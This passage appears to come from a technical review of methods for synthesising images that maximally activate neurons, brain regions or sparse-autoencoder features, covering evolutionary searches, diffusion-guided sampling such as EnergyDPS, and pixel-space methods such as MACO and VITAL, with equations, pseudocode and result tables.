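The search used only the networks' responses, so the results suggest it could also work on a closed model that returns numerical scores. However, Xiao and Kreiman ran the networks themselves and did not test a commercial interface, which might round its scores, charge for each query or return only a label. Most interfaces also hide internal activations, which would limit the search to the model's outputs.

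### Noise and the choice of search algorithm

A biological neuron responds differently each time the same image appears. Xiao and Kreiman simulated this variation by drawing random spike counts, with an average of about 20 spikes for a good image. They compared the genetic algorithm with two alternatives. Finite-difference gradient descent estimates a gradient from small changes to the code, and natural evolution strategies adjusts a distribution of codes. Without noise, both alternatives did better than the genetic algorithm in CaffeNet's deeper layers and worse in its earlier ones. With noise, the genetic algorithm was at least as good in every layer tested, and the finite-difference method often failed to find images that produced strong responses.

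Wang and Ponce later found a better algorithm, covariance matrix adaptation (CMA). In each generation, CMA draws codes from a cloud of possible codes, moves the cloud's centre towards those with the strongest responses, and adjusts the cloud's width and shape. In tests on AlexNet with 3,000 images per run, CMA algorithms reached activations 67% higher on average than the genetic algorithm. The improvement was 96% without noise and 46% at the highest noise level.

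In 12 paired experiments on two monkeys, final responses were 44% higher with CMA than with the genetic algorithm. The comparison may slightly favour CMA, because Wang and Ponce tuned some of its settings but used published settings for the genetic algorithm. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since Xiao and Kreiman found that the genetic algorithm worked about equally well with a wide range of settings.

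CMA succeeded without much help from covariance matrix adaptation, which should stretch the cloud of samples in promising directions. The default learning rate for the matrix falls with the square of the code's length, so with 4,096 numbers the cloud stayed almost perfectly round.

Wang and Ponce attribute the success instead to how the search narrows. In the fc6 generator, the direction of a code largely determines the pattern in the image, while its length mainly affects contrast. As the search proceeded, the codes grew longer but their spread shrank only slightly, so the average angle between codes in a generation fell from about 90 degrees to 29. The search therefore compares very different patterns at first and later refines a single pattern.

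They tested this explanation with an algorithm that fixes the code's length and reduces the angle on a schedule, without adapting the cloud's shape. It reached about 7% higher activation than the version of CMA used in monkeys, but only without noise. The growing length also makes rising responses harder to interpret. Higher contrast usually excites neurons more, so some of the gain in a CMA run may come from contrast and not from a better pattern.

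### Two generators on the same neurons

Xiao and Kreiman found that several generators trained to invert different AlexNet layers gave similar activations for classifier outputs. Nguyen and colleagues had seen clear differences between such generators, but they judged how recognisable the images were, and recognisability did not correlate with activation.

The choice matters more when the generators produce very different kinds of image. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran CMA searches with two generators, DeePSim (the fc6 generator) and BigGAN, at once for the same recording site. They kept 154 paired runs from two monkeys and counted a run as successful if it significantly raised the firing rate.

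| Visual area | DeePSim successes | BigGAN successes |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (early) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 (intermediate) | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex (late) | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

BigGAN's code has 256 numbers, compared with DeePSim's 4,096, but searches using BigGAN failed on every V1 site. A shorter code doesn't help if the generator cannot easily produce the features that excite the neuron. BigGAN tends to produce whole objects, whereas DeePSim can also produce loose contours, spots and textures. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* attributes this flexibility to how DeePSim learned to turn classifier features into images.

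The measure of success somewhat disadvantages BigGAN, because its first images already excited the neurons more than DeePSim's did, which left less room for improvement. But DeePSim's final images also produced stronger responses in V1 and V4. In the posterior inferotemporal cortex, the final responses were about equal. When both searches succeeded there, BigGAN reached 80% of its gain in 17.7 generations on average, compared with 22.3 for DeePSim.

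In artificial networks, by contrast, DeePSim gave higher activations than BigGAN in every layer Wang and Ponce tested, including the final classification layer. Tests on networks are therefore an unreliable way to choose a generator for neurons late in the visual system.

### Optimising pixels through a model of the brain

Another approach is to record responses to a fixed set of images, train a model to predict them, and then optimise an image to maximise the model's predicted response. Since the model has gradients, the search can take thousands of steps without further recordings, and it can optimise pixels directly. But this approach assumes that the model's predictions remain accurate for images unlike those it was trained on.

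Ponce and colleagues tested this assumption on two sites in one monkey. They modelled each site's responses to natural images using the fc6 activations of AlexNet, then used the model to optimise both pixels and generator codes. Images evolved directly from the neurons' responses excited the sites significantly more than either kind of model-based image. The model underpredicted responses to the evolved images and overpredicted responses to the model-based ones. It clearly failed to extrapolate, but a model that used more layers or was trained on the evolved images might do better.

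Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, applied the approach to the human brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. The fMRI signal is slow, so an evolutionary search with thousands of images would be impractical.

They began with brain recordings from six people who had watched two hours of film clips. For each clip they extracted about 78,000 features from 21 layers of the Inception V3 classifier, then fitted a weighted sum of these features to each voxel's response. The weights act as an extra output layer, so backpropagation can compute the gradient of a predicted brain response with respect to the image. The search ran for 2,500 steps and adjusted the image's Fourier coefficients, which describe it as a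 sum of waves. Between steps, they randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled the image by small amounts to discourage noisy patterns.

They first subtracted the average weights of the other voxels or regions to isolate what is distinctive about the target. The resulting image maximises the difference between the target's response and that of other parts of the brain, so it may not be the image that would excite the target most.

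Two hours of film provide 3,600 two-second measurements, far fewer than the number of features, so many combinations of weights would fit the data about equally well. The method selects one by penalising large weights. The method predicted responses to new film clips accurately, but synthetic images are a harder test.

Shinkle and Lescroart made images for five brain regions and showed them to people in a scanner. They report individual results for two people, and in both, four of the five regions responded most to the images made for them. The difference was significant for three regions in one person and for only one, a face-selective area, in the other. Images based on predictions averaged across four people also worked on four different people, with significant differences in three regions.

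These results show that the images can activate a target region selectively, but the tests did not compare them with photographs. The team also made images for single voxels, including some that suggest a previously unknown body-selective area, but did not test these in the scanner.

### Do repeated searches find the same image?

Ponce and colleagues evolved images for one inferotemporal neuron three times. Each time, the result was a brown object on a plain background, topped by a smaller pink or brown area with several dark spots. The differences between the images could mean that the neuron responds equally well to several variants, but noisy responses and the randomness of the search could also produce them.

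Agreement between runs can also mislead. When Szabó and colleagues generated faces, a patch with a characteristic shape appeared to the right of the centre in images for several neurons and in simulated runs. They identified it as an artefact of the generator. A feature shared between runs is therefore better evidence about a neuron if it is absent from images evolved for other neurons.

Noiseless artificial units allow a cleaner test. When Xiao and Kreiman started the search from ten different sets of random codes, the final activations typically varied by less than 10%, but the images differed in detail. They then blended the codes of two final images. In deeper layers, the halfway image excited the unit less than either original but more than most photographs did. The two images may lie on separate peaks, or on one curved ridge where a straight line between two points passes through lower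 ground.

In deeper layers, searches that started from the 20 ImageNet photographs with the highest activations reached higher final values than searches from random starts. Similar scores from several random starts are therefore weak evidence that a search has found the maximum.

In their 2026 experiments, Wang and Ponce took the final code from a BigGAN search, varied it along 10 to 20 directions, and measured the neuron's response. When the search had raised the firing rate strongly, 52% of the directions with a significant effect gave a bell-shaped curve, usually with its peak near the final image. After weaker searches, only 25% gave such a curve. A strong search thus often ends near a local peak, but these measurements cannot rule out other peaks farther away.

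Searches with different generators gave very different pictures for the same neuron. In one case, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface, and BigGAN produced a bird on grass whose neck had a similar curved edge. Across many sites, the parts of the two images most closely linked to the response overlapped more for the same site than for different sites, but the overlap was small. The median correlation was 0.13 for the same site and 0.004 for different sites.

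Images that evoke the same average firing rate can differ in the timing of the response. In the posterior inferotemporal cortex, DeePSim images gave stronger responses 50 to 90 milliseconds after they appeared, while BigGAN images gave stronger responses from 110 milliseconds onwards. The search scores each image by its average response, so it treats images with equal averages as equally good.

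## Diffusion models as the image prior

Since 2023, several groups have put a diffusion model in place of the generator. To train one, a program mixes a photograph $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises, so at the last step almost nothing of the photograph remains. A network learns to predict the noise from $x_t$, and its prediction $\hat\varepsilon$ gives an estimate of the clean image:

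$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves to a slightly cleaner version. Early on, $\hat x_0$, the model's estimate of the clean image, is a blurred average of many possible images. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion run this process in the compressed space of an autoencoder. The encoder reduces a 512-by-512-pixel photograph from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, and the decoder turns those numbers back into pixels. A text encoder converts a written prompt into vectors that influence every denoising step.

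The starting noise is the closest counterpart to a latent code. If the sampler adds no further noise, the image is a fixed function of the starting noise and the prompt, just as a generator's image is a fixed function of its code. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) searches over the starting noise and separate text vectors for each step. The neuron's gradient has to pass back through the decoder and the whole denoising process. Storing all the intermediate values would take too much memory, so the program recomputes them as needed. Other researchers had labelled one neuron in an ImageNet classifier as a misleading cue for the class "fiddler crab". Images that maximise and minimise its activation suggest it responds to sand.

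### Searching for a prompt

Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, leave the noise random and search only over the prompt. The text encoder receives a prompt as a list of vectors, one for each word or part of a word. Some of these stay fixed, for example those for "the shape of", and the search changes the rest, which need not match any real word. The objective is an average over the noise $z$:

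$$t^* = \arg\max_t\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim N(0,I)}\left[a(G(z,t))\right]$$

Here $G$ is the whole diffusion model, including the decoder, and $t$ is the prompt. The search runs as follows:

```
given: diffusion model G, condition network, target neuron
t <- fixed words plus a few free vectors
repeat:
    z <- fresh random noise
    x <- G(z, t), using fewer than 10 denoising steps
    a <- activation of the target neuron for x
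    g <- gradient of a with respect to the free vectors
    free vectors <- free vectors + step_size * g
return t
```

Ordinary diffusion sampling can take hundreds of steps, so Pennisi and colleagues use a faster variant called a latent consistency model. They draw new noise each time because a prompt optimised for one noise pattern stops producing varied images for others.

The free vectors serve as the latent code. Once they are found, every new $z$ gives another image without a further search, as in Li and colleagues' search for a BigGAN class embedding. But the objective doesn't reward covering everything that excites the neuron, because a prompt that always produces the kind of image that excites it most scores at least as well as one that produces several kinds.

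For one ImageNet classifier, the images for "padlock" showed a wood pattern but no padlock, which suggests that the classifier treats wood as evidence for the class. Pennisi and colleagues automated this kind of check for individual features. A separate program looks for the named object in ten generated images, and the method labels the feature as spurious if the object fills too little of the picture on average.

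Free vectors can't be read as text, so *DEXTER* restricts the search to real words. BERT, a language model trained to fill gaps in sentences, chooses the words. BERT stays frozen, and the search adjusts a few vectors placed before the sentence, which change the words BERT predicts. Choosing a word is a discrete step with no useful gradient, so *DEXTER* uses the Gumbel-softmax, a random choice with an approximate gradient. The signal that reached the adjustable vectors was still too weak, so *DEXTER* also records the word that has worked best so far in each gap and trains the vectors to make BERT predict it.

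In a test on 30 ImageNet classes with 100 images each, this second training signal raised the average number of images that activated the intended output from 12 to about 75 per class. Using the class name as the prompt gave 65. The search improved on the class name mostly in the 15 classes for which the classifier relies on misleading cues, where it averaged 63 images against 43. This is plausible, because a class name describes the object but not the background that the classifier has learned to expect. In the 15 classes for which the classifier relies on genuine features of the object, the averages were 88 and 86. The results varied widely between classes, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

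### The closest distribution to natural images

Unlike class outputs, most hidden units have no name to start from. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) study such units in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. An SAE is a network that learns to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is an SAE feature, and its strength for a given image serves as the activation.

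They start by asking which distribution of images should represent a feature. Let $s(x)$ be the feature's activation for image $x$ and $p(x)$ the distribution of natural images. The new distribution $q$ should have an average activation of at least $m$ and otherwise stay as close to $p$ as possible. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

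which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The solution is

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[e^{\beta s(x)}\right]$$

To see why, note that $\log(q_\beta/p)$ equals $\beta s - \log Z(\beta)$. Any other distribution $q$ therefore satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[s] - \log Z(\beta)$$

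Now choose $\beta$ so that the average activation under $q_\beta$ is exactly $m$. Under any permitted $q$ the average is at least $m$, so the last two terms add up to at least $\beta m - \log Z(\beta)$, which is the divergence of $q_\beta$ itself from $p$. This gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta) + \mathrm{KL}(q_\beta\,\|\,p)$$

The first term on the right is zero only if $q$ is $q_\beta$, so every other permitted distribution is further from $p$ than $q_\beta$ is. If ordinary images already have an average activation of $m$, then $\beta = 0$ and $q_\beta$ is $p$ itself. Raising $m$ above that average requires a higher $\beta$.

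This is the same exponential weighting as in the samplers over normally distributed codes, but applied to natural images instead of the generator's images. In those samplers the researcher chose $\beta$, whereas here each $\beta$ gives the solution for one level of average activation.

Collecting the top photographs discards every image below an activation threshold. Zhou and colleagues compared this sharp cut-off with exponential weighting in a two-dimensional example with four clusters, matching the average activation. At the highest average activation, the total variation distance from the original distribution (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.51 with exponential weighting and 0.62 with the cut-off.

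Weighting also keeps some images that excite the feature only moderately, and these can show things that a search for the maximum would miss. For one feature, images with high activation showed a tennis ball, while images with low activation showed green courts and line markings.

A drawback of constraining only the average activation is that some samples may not excite a rare feature. Suppose one natural image in a million has an activation of 20 and all the others have zero. The closest distribution with an average of 16 then consists of 80% images with the feature and 20% ordinary images without it. Real features vary more gradually than this.

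### Guiding every denoising step

To sample from this target, Zhou and colleagues change the denoising process itself. Their method, EnergyDPS, adds one push per step:

```
given: diffusion model, feature s, strength β, step sizes ζ[i]
x <- pure random noise
for i = N down to 1:
    x0_hat <- estimate of the clean image behind x
    g      <- gradient of s(x0_hat) with respect to x
    x      <- the next, slightly cleaner image from the usual denoising step
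    x      <- x + ζ[i] * β * g
return x
```

The network under study receives the estimated clean image because it has not learned to process heavily noisy images. The gradient then passes back through the denoising network, which filters it much as a generator does.

In EnergyDPS, the noisy image takes the place of a compact latent code. In the main experiments it has as many numbers as the finished picture, 196,608 for a 256-by-256-pixel image. EnergyDPS has all three parts of the PPGN update: the denoiser supplies the prior, the feature supplies the condition, and most steps add fresh noise. Unlike PPGN-x, EnergyDPS lowers the noise level gradually, and each run from new noise gives one image.

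Neuroscientists had already used guidance of this kind. *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023) guides a diffusion model with a network that predicts brain responses, and notes that the images still need testing in a scanner. *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (2025) applies the same procedure with a different predictor. It generates 200 images for each group of brain regions and displays the five with the highest predicted response, so the displayed images are closer to a maximum than to a representative sample. *Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex* (2025) starts from existing pictures, such as a face or a car, and uses guidance to study groups of variables fitted to recordings from two macaques. *MindPilot* (2026) uses electrical recordings from the scalp to guide the diffusion model in a closed loop.

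### Why a prompt can be too narrow a channel

The inequality that identifies the target also applies to the distributions that prompts can produce. Even the best of these is further from natural images than $q_\beta$ is, by at least its own divergence from $q_\beta$. If no prompt produces anything close to $q_\beta$, a prompt search will yield less natural images or a weaker activation.

This argument holds for any restricted family of images, including those of the fc6 generator, and it doesn't establish how large the excess is. The number of adjustable values isn't the obstacle. Zhou and colleagues ran DiffExplainer with five free vectors, each with 768 numbers in the version of Stable Diffusion they used. The total of 3,840 is nearly as many as in an fc6 code.

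The more likely obstacle is how the diffusion model learned to use those numbers. It learned from captions, which name objects, places and styles but rarely mention, for example, that the brushstrokes run from the top left to the bottom right. The random noise determines much of what captions leave out, and a prompt search averages over that noise.

Limiting the search to real words restricts it even further. For a feature whose images suggest wings, Zhou and colleagues reached an activation of at most 1.4 with *DEXTER*, while other methods reached about 15. They report that this kind of search was unstable for SAE features and often lost the activation altogether. DiffExplainer's free vectors reached high activations, but viewers found the images hard to interpret.

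### The comparison on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues tested the methods on a convolutional version of DINOv3, an image model that learns without labels. They trained a variant of a sparse autoencoder on one intermediate layer's activations for a million ImageNet photographs, then picked 100 features at random from those with high activations. They tuned each method so that its images activated a feature about as strongly as the four ImageNet photographs that activated it most. The baseline without a generator was MACO, which optimises an image directly.

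Four people and two AI models rated how clearly sets of four images shared a concept, without being told which method had produced them. They gave 1 for no visible concept, 2 for a vague hint, 3 for a reasonably visible concept and 4 for a very clear one.

| Method | Average activation | Clarity, people | Clarity, GPT-5.4 | Clarity, Gemini | Seconds per image | GPU memory (MiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
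| MACO | 16.51 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 | 48 | 7,765 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 | 217 | 26,471 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 | 96 | 14,567 |

All six raters gave EnergyDPS the highest average. The size of its lead over MACO is less certain, because the four people disagreed a great deal. One of them gave EnergyDPS 3.57 and MACO 1.02, while the other three people's averages are 2.65 and 2.35. The lead over DiffExplainer doesn't depend on any one rater in this way. The published human averages appear to include only the first three people. With all four, the averages are 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer.

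The raters judged whether the four images had something in common, without seeing any photographs that excite the feature. Their scores therefore measure how clearly the images share a theme, and the activation is the only evidence that the images represent the feature. The scoring also favours sets of similar images. Four images of tennis balls could score higher than two of balls and two of empty courts, even if the second set represented the feature better.

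The automatic image-quality measures QualiCLIP and NRQM gave mixed results. On QualiCLIP, EnergyDPS scored 0.58, MACO 0.42 and DiffExplainer 0.33, but on NRQM, EnergyDPS and DiffExplainer were practically equal. In a later layer of the same network, EnergyDPS and MACO also had nearly identical QualiCLIP scores.

EnergyDPS takes twice as long as MACO and nearly twice the memory. Generating four images for each of 100 features takes almost 11 hours on one H100 graphics processor, or just under 400 seconds per feature. Zhou and colleagues report that scanning ImageNet for the top photographs takes much longer, 4,252 seconds. But a single scan can record the activations of every feature, so scanning may well be the fastest method for a large dictionary.

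In a smaller test, Zhou and colleagues used EnergyDPS on 100 SAE features and 100 individual neurons. Clarity ratings from GPT-5.4 averaged 2.90 for the features and 2.24 for the neurons. This supports the choice of features over neurons, although the evidence comes from one AI rater.

### Does the guided sampler reach its target?

Zhou and colleagues prove that guided denoising would sample exactly from $q_\beta$ if every step used the right correction. The correction depends on how the probability of a noisy image changes when the clean images behind it follow $q_\beta$ instead of $p$. By Bayes' rule, it is

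$$\nabla_{x_t} \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta s(x_0)} \mid x_t\right]$$

where the average runs over all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy image $x_t$. This average is too expensive to compute, so EnergyDPS uses the gradient of $\beta s(\hat x_0)$, which depends only on the feature's response to the average clean image.

The two can differ greatly while the noise is high. Suppose a noisy image has a 99% chance of becoming a beach and a 1% chance of becoming a dog, and that a dog feature has an activation of 10 for dogs and zero for beaches. With $\beta = 1$, the average of $e^{\beta s}$ is about 221, and nearly all of it comes from the dog. The correct sampler would therefore push strongly towards the dog. But the estimated clean image looks almost entirely like a beach and may not activate the feature at all, so EnergyDPS would have little gradient. By the time the feature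 responds, the composition may already be fixed, so the method could miss rare kinds of image that the target should include.

Other details move the results further from the target distribution. The step sizes $\zeta_i$ come from a method for restoring damaged images, and Zhou and colleagues adjust the guidance until the activation matches the desired level, so $\beta$ no longer has its exact theoretical meaning. They also switch the guidance off at any step where the activation exceeds a preset cap, which the exact target doesn't have. The capped sampler tends to bring every run to a similar activation, whereas the target can include images with much higher activations as well as images with ordinary ones.

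Their experiments don't establish how large the resulting error is. In a two-dimensional test with exact gradients, EnergyDPS stayed closer to the original distribution than top-scoring selection or regularised optimisation did. But the regulariser in that test favoured points higher in the plane, regardless of the original distribution, so regularised optimisation was bound to move away from it. The test also compares each method with $p$, not $q_\beta$.

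For one DINOv3 feature, Zhou and colleagues compared 2,000 guided images with 2,000 unguided ones using the Kernel Inception Distance, a measure of how much two sets of images differ. Two unguided sets differed by 0.32. Guided images differed from unguided ones by 29.7 at an average activation of 6.2 and by 64.7 at 16.2. They rightly regard the steady rise as consistent with their theory, but almost any method that pushes images away from the prior would produce a rise. The measurement also can't show whether the images moved further than necessary.

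A more direct check at low guidance strengths would be to generate many unguided images, weight each by $e^{\beta s}$, and compare the weighted set with guided samples. This would not work for a rare feature at an average activation of 16, because too few unguided images would excite it.

Zhou and colleagues accept the approximation because it is general. An existing alternative trains a network to predict the correction, but the network would have to be retrained for every feature and strength, much as outsourced diffusion sampling needs a new network for each target. On current evidence, EnergyDPS is a good way to produce clear images at a chosen activation, but the proportions of different kinds of image in its output are not reliable estimates of those in $q_\beta$.

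Even a perfect sampler's results would depend on the diffusion model used as the prior for natural images. The QualiCLIP score of EnergyDPS fell from 0.58 to 0.48 with a diffusion model trained only on faces.

### Optimising the autoencoder's latent image

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, study the features inside a version of Stable Diffusion adapted to artistic styles. Their method, latent visualization by optimization (LVO), uses the autoencoder's latent image as its code. The denoising network takes such latents as input, so the gradient does not need to pass through the decoder. The diffusion model is therefore the condition network here, and the decoder only displays the final result.

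```
given: denoising network, feature s inside it, encoder, decoder
t <- a noise level at which the feature is often active
P <- image generated while strengthening the feature inside the network
z <- encoder(P)
repeat 100 times:
    z' <- z, randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled by a small amount
    optionally, mix z' with fresh noise to match level t
    g  <- gradient of (activation of s for z' - penalties) with respect to z
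    g  <- g with its fine detail weakened
    z  <- z + step_size * g
return decoder(z)
```

One penalty discourages latent values outside the range from −3 to 3, which were rare in the decoder's training. Another keeps the latent's mean close to 0 and its standard deviation close to 1.

The starting image $P$ was essential. Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared it with random noise as the starting point for six ordinary channels and six SAE features. All 12 searches that started from random noise ended in noise, while those that started from the image-like $P$ produced hills, wood textures, feathers and flowers.

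The penalties could not have prevented this, because they don't favour latents that decode to a coherent picture. Random noise satisfies them, since numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution have the right mean and spread, and 99.7% of them lie between −3 and 3.

The layout of the code may also matter. A Stable Diffusion latent is a 64-by-64 grid with four numbers at each position, and each position mainly describes the corresponding patch of the picture. Szokalski and Modrzejewski note that a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels remains useful on this grid, so in that respect the latent resembles a small image. No single number sets the overall composition, which was also one explanation for the scattered fragments that DGN-AM produced from convolutional codes. Compressing an image therefore does not by itself provide a prior that keeps a search realistic.

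The spatial layout can't be the whole explanation, though. When Szokalski and Modrzejewski targeted early layers of the same network, even a simple version of the search gave clear patterns. They attribute the noise in deeper layers to the gradient's long path, since each convolutional block adds high-frequency patterns to the gradient. The experiments do not separate the effect of the path from the effect of the code.

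When the search begins from a strong starting image, the result may reflect that image rather than the search. For one SAE feature, the optimised images consistently showed diagonal strokes, with activations of 7 to 10.6 compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal use. The starting images had no consistent diagonal, so the strokes came from the search. The training pictures that activated the feature varied greatly in content but shared a diagonal composition that would have been easy to overlook. For another feature, the search produced human figures at two noise levels, but at a third level the result looked much like the starting image and had an activation of only 1.8.

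Szokalski and Modrzejewski tuned the settings by eye and presented selected features without counting how many gave clear images, so their examples show that the method can work but not how often. The search is plain optimisation, so any variety comes from different starting images and random changes during the search.

Researchers can also study such features without synthesising a preferred image. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces how features in the image generator FLUX influence one another, then strengthens or suppresses some of them during generation and examines the resulting image. This shows how a feature affects the output, whereas LVO searches for the input that activates it.

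## How far pixel-space methods can go without a generator

Generators and diffusion models get their realism from the images they were trained on, which makes it hard to tell what in a picture comes from the neuron. Fel, Boissin and colleagues avoid such models for this reason in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. Like some other researchers, they search over pixels instead and use simple rules to keep the picture readable.

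### Penalties and random transformations

The noise in a plain pixel search is mostly high-frequency, meaning that it switches between light and dark within a few pixels. *Feature Visualization* traces part of this noise to the way a network shrinks its grids. When a filter skips positions or a pooling step discards values, the gradient becomes stronger at some pixels than at others, forming a checkerboard pattern. Each step of the search adds a little of this pattern to the image.

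One remedy is to subtract a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, known as the total variation:

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j} |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}|$$

Another is to blur the image slightly after every step. Blurring multiplies the Fourier coefficient $z_k$ of the wave with frequency $k$ by a number slightly below one, and the finer the wave, the smaller the number:

$$z_k \leftarrow (1-\lambda_k)\,z_k + \text{gradient step}$$

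This is the same shrinkage that a Gaussian prior on pixels produces, except with a separate strength for each frequency. But sharp edges also consist partly of high frequencies, so blurring weakens them along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of a similar colour, preserves edges somewhat better.

Random transformations work differently. At every step, the program shifts, rotates and rescales the image a little before passing it to the network, so the search maximises an average over transformations $\tau$:

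$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[a(\tau(x))\right]$$

A fine noise pattern may excite the neuron only when it lines up with the network's grid, so a shift of one pixel can ruin its effect, while an eye or a patch of fur still excites the neuron after such a shift. Olah and colleagues shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, and then shift it again by up to 8 pixels.

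### The same search in Fourier coordinates

Penalties and transformations change the objective. Olah and colleagues also change the coordinates in which the search takes its steps. Instead of pixel values, they adjust rescaled Fourier coefficients $z$:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns waves back into pixels, and $\odot$ multiplies each coefficient by its own weight $w_k$. The weights are larger for low frequencies, which are stronger in photographs. Red, green and blue values also tend to rise and fall together, so the program replaces them with three mixtures that are uncorrelated in the training images.

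A gradient step of size $\epsilon$ on $z$ changes the wave of frequency $k$ by $\epsilon\,w_k^2\,g_k$, where $g_k$ is the gradient for that wave. The weights $w_k$ follow the pattern in photographs, where a wave's strength is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. An image 224 pixels wide can hold waves of 1 to 112 cycles across its width, so the same gradient changes the broadest wave about $112^2$, or 12,500, times as much as the finest. Olah and colleagues use an optimiser that evens out the step sizes, which brings the ratio closer to 112.

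The rescaling resembles what a generator does to a gradient, but a generator with a 4,096-number code also removes every direction that its code cannot produce. The Fourier transform removes no directions, so every image, including every fooling image, still has its own coordinates $z$, and the objective peaks at the same images as before. The method takes only the typical strength of each frequency and the correlations between the three colour channels from data. Neither contains any information about eyes or wheels, so the change of coordinates does not add a learned image model.

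The path still matters because a different path can lead to a different peak, and because the search stops long before it reaches one. Olah and colleagues stop after 2,560 steps and report that the activation keeps rising if the search continues for exponentially longer. They could not tell whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or also lead it to better peaks. The coordinates still seemed to reduce the noise without any of the other techniques.

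Zhu and Cangelosi combined Fourier coordinates with random transformations and ran 1,000 steps on each of their four networks. They judged by eye that the images for "ladybug", "monarch butterfly" and "pineapple" showed the right features in all four. The smallest network, MobileNet, tended to give clusters of repeated objects, and the vision transformer gave more diffuse pictures without clear boundaries.

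### MACO: fixed magnitudes and free phases

Fel and colleagues found that the Fourier method fails on large modern networks, no matter how many transformations they added. The images it produced for a vision transformer had far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. The team did not see this with older networks such as VGG.

Their method, MACO, separates each Fourier coefficient into a magnitude $r$, the strength of the wave, and a phase $\varphi$, which determines where its crests fall. People recognise objects mainly from the phases, so MACO fixes the magnitudes at their averages over natural images and searches only over the phases:

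```
r <- average magnitude of every wave over natural images
φ <- random phases between -π and π
importance <- 0 for every pixel
repeat 256 times:
    x  <- inverse Fourier transform of r * exp(iφ)
    x' <- a random crop of x, about a quarter of it on average,
          enlarged, with a little random noise
    a  <- activation of the target neuron for x'
    φ  <- φ + step_size * gradient of a with respect to φ
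    importance <- importance + size of the gradient at every pixel
return x, made transparent where the importance is low
```

Unlike a change of coordinates, MACO's constraint restricts the set of possible images. Erhan and colleagues fixed the overall magnitude of their images, and MACO in effect fixes the magnitude of every wave separately. This is a very weak model of photographs. An image with natural magnitudes and random phases satisfies the constraint perfectly, but it looks something like a picture of clouds. The constraint also excludes real images with unusually fine or unusually smooth textures, and Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some features may only show up in images that depart from the natural spectrum.

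To test the method, they generated 500 class images for each of three networks and ran six other classifiers on them. For a ResNet, the other classifiers assigned 82% to 97% of the MACO images to the intended class, compared with 20% to 64% of the images from the Fourier method. For a vision transformer, they assigned 48% to 84% of the MACO images and 25% to 62% of the Fourier images to the intended class. The differences in FID were much smaller, with MACO scoring 313 against 318 for the ResNet and 242 against 258 for the transformer.

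A test on another transformer suggests that the fixed magnitudes are only partly responsible for MACO's results. Removing the random crops and noise from MACO raised the FID from 208 to 325. The Fourier method without its transformations had an FID of 313, so by this measure fixed magnitudes alone made the images no more realistic than free ones did. MACO still did slightly better on a second measure, the distance inside the network from real images of the same class. Removing the crops and noise also raised the raw class score from about 5 to nearly 12. The transformations therefore make the images more realistic but weaken the response.

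### VITAL: matching activations instead of maximising one

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) changes an image's pixels until the activations in a few layers of the network have the same distribution as they do for reference photographs, and does not maximise the activation at all. For a class output, the references are random photographs of the class, and for a hidden neuron they are the patches of training images that excite it most.

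To compare two distributions, the program takes the $n$ values of one channel, sorts them, does the same for the references, and penalises the difference between values of equal rank:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(v_{(k)} - v^{\text{ref}}_{(k)}\right)^2$$

Here $v_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest value for the generated image and $v^{\text{ref}}_{(k)}$ is the average of the $k$-th largest values for the references. A picture covered in dog eyes produces far too many high values in a channel that responds to eyes, so the loss discourages the repetition common in other pixel methods. But sorting discards positions, which may be one reason VITAL still has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

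For hidden neurons, the program also weights each activation by how much it contributes to the target neuron. Photographs that activate a beak detector often contain grass, and without the weights the generated image would contain grass too.

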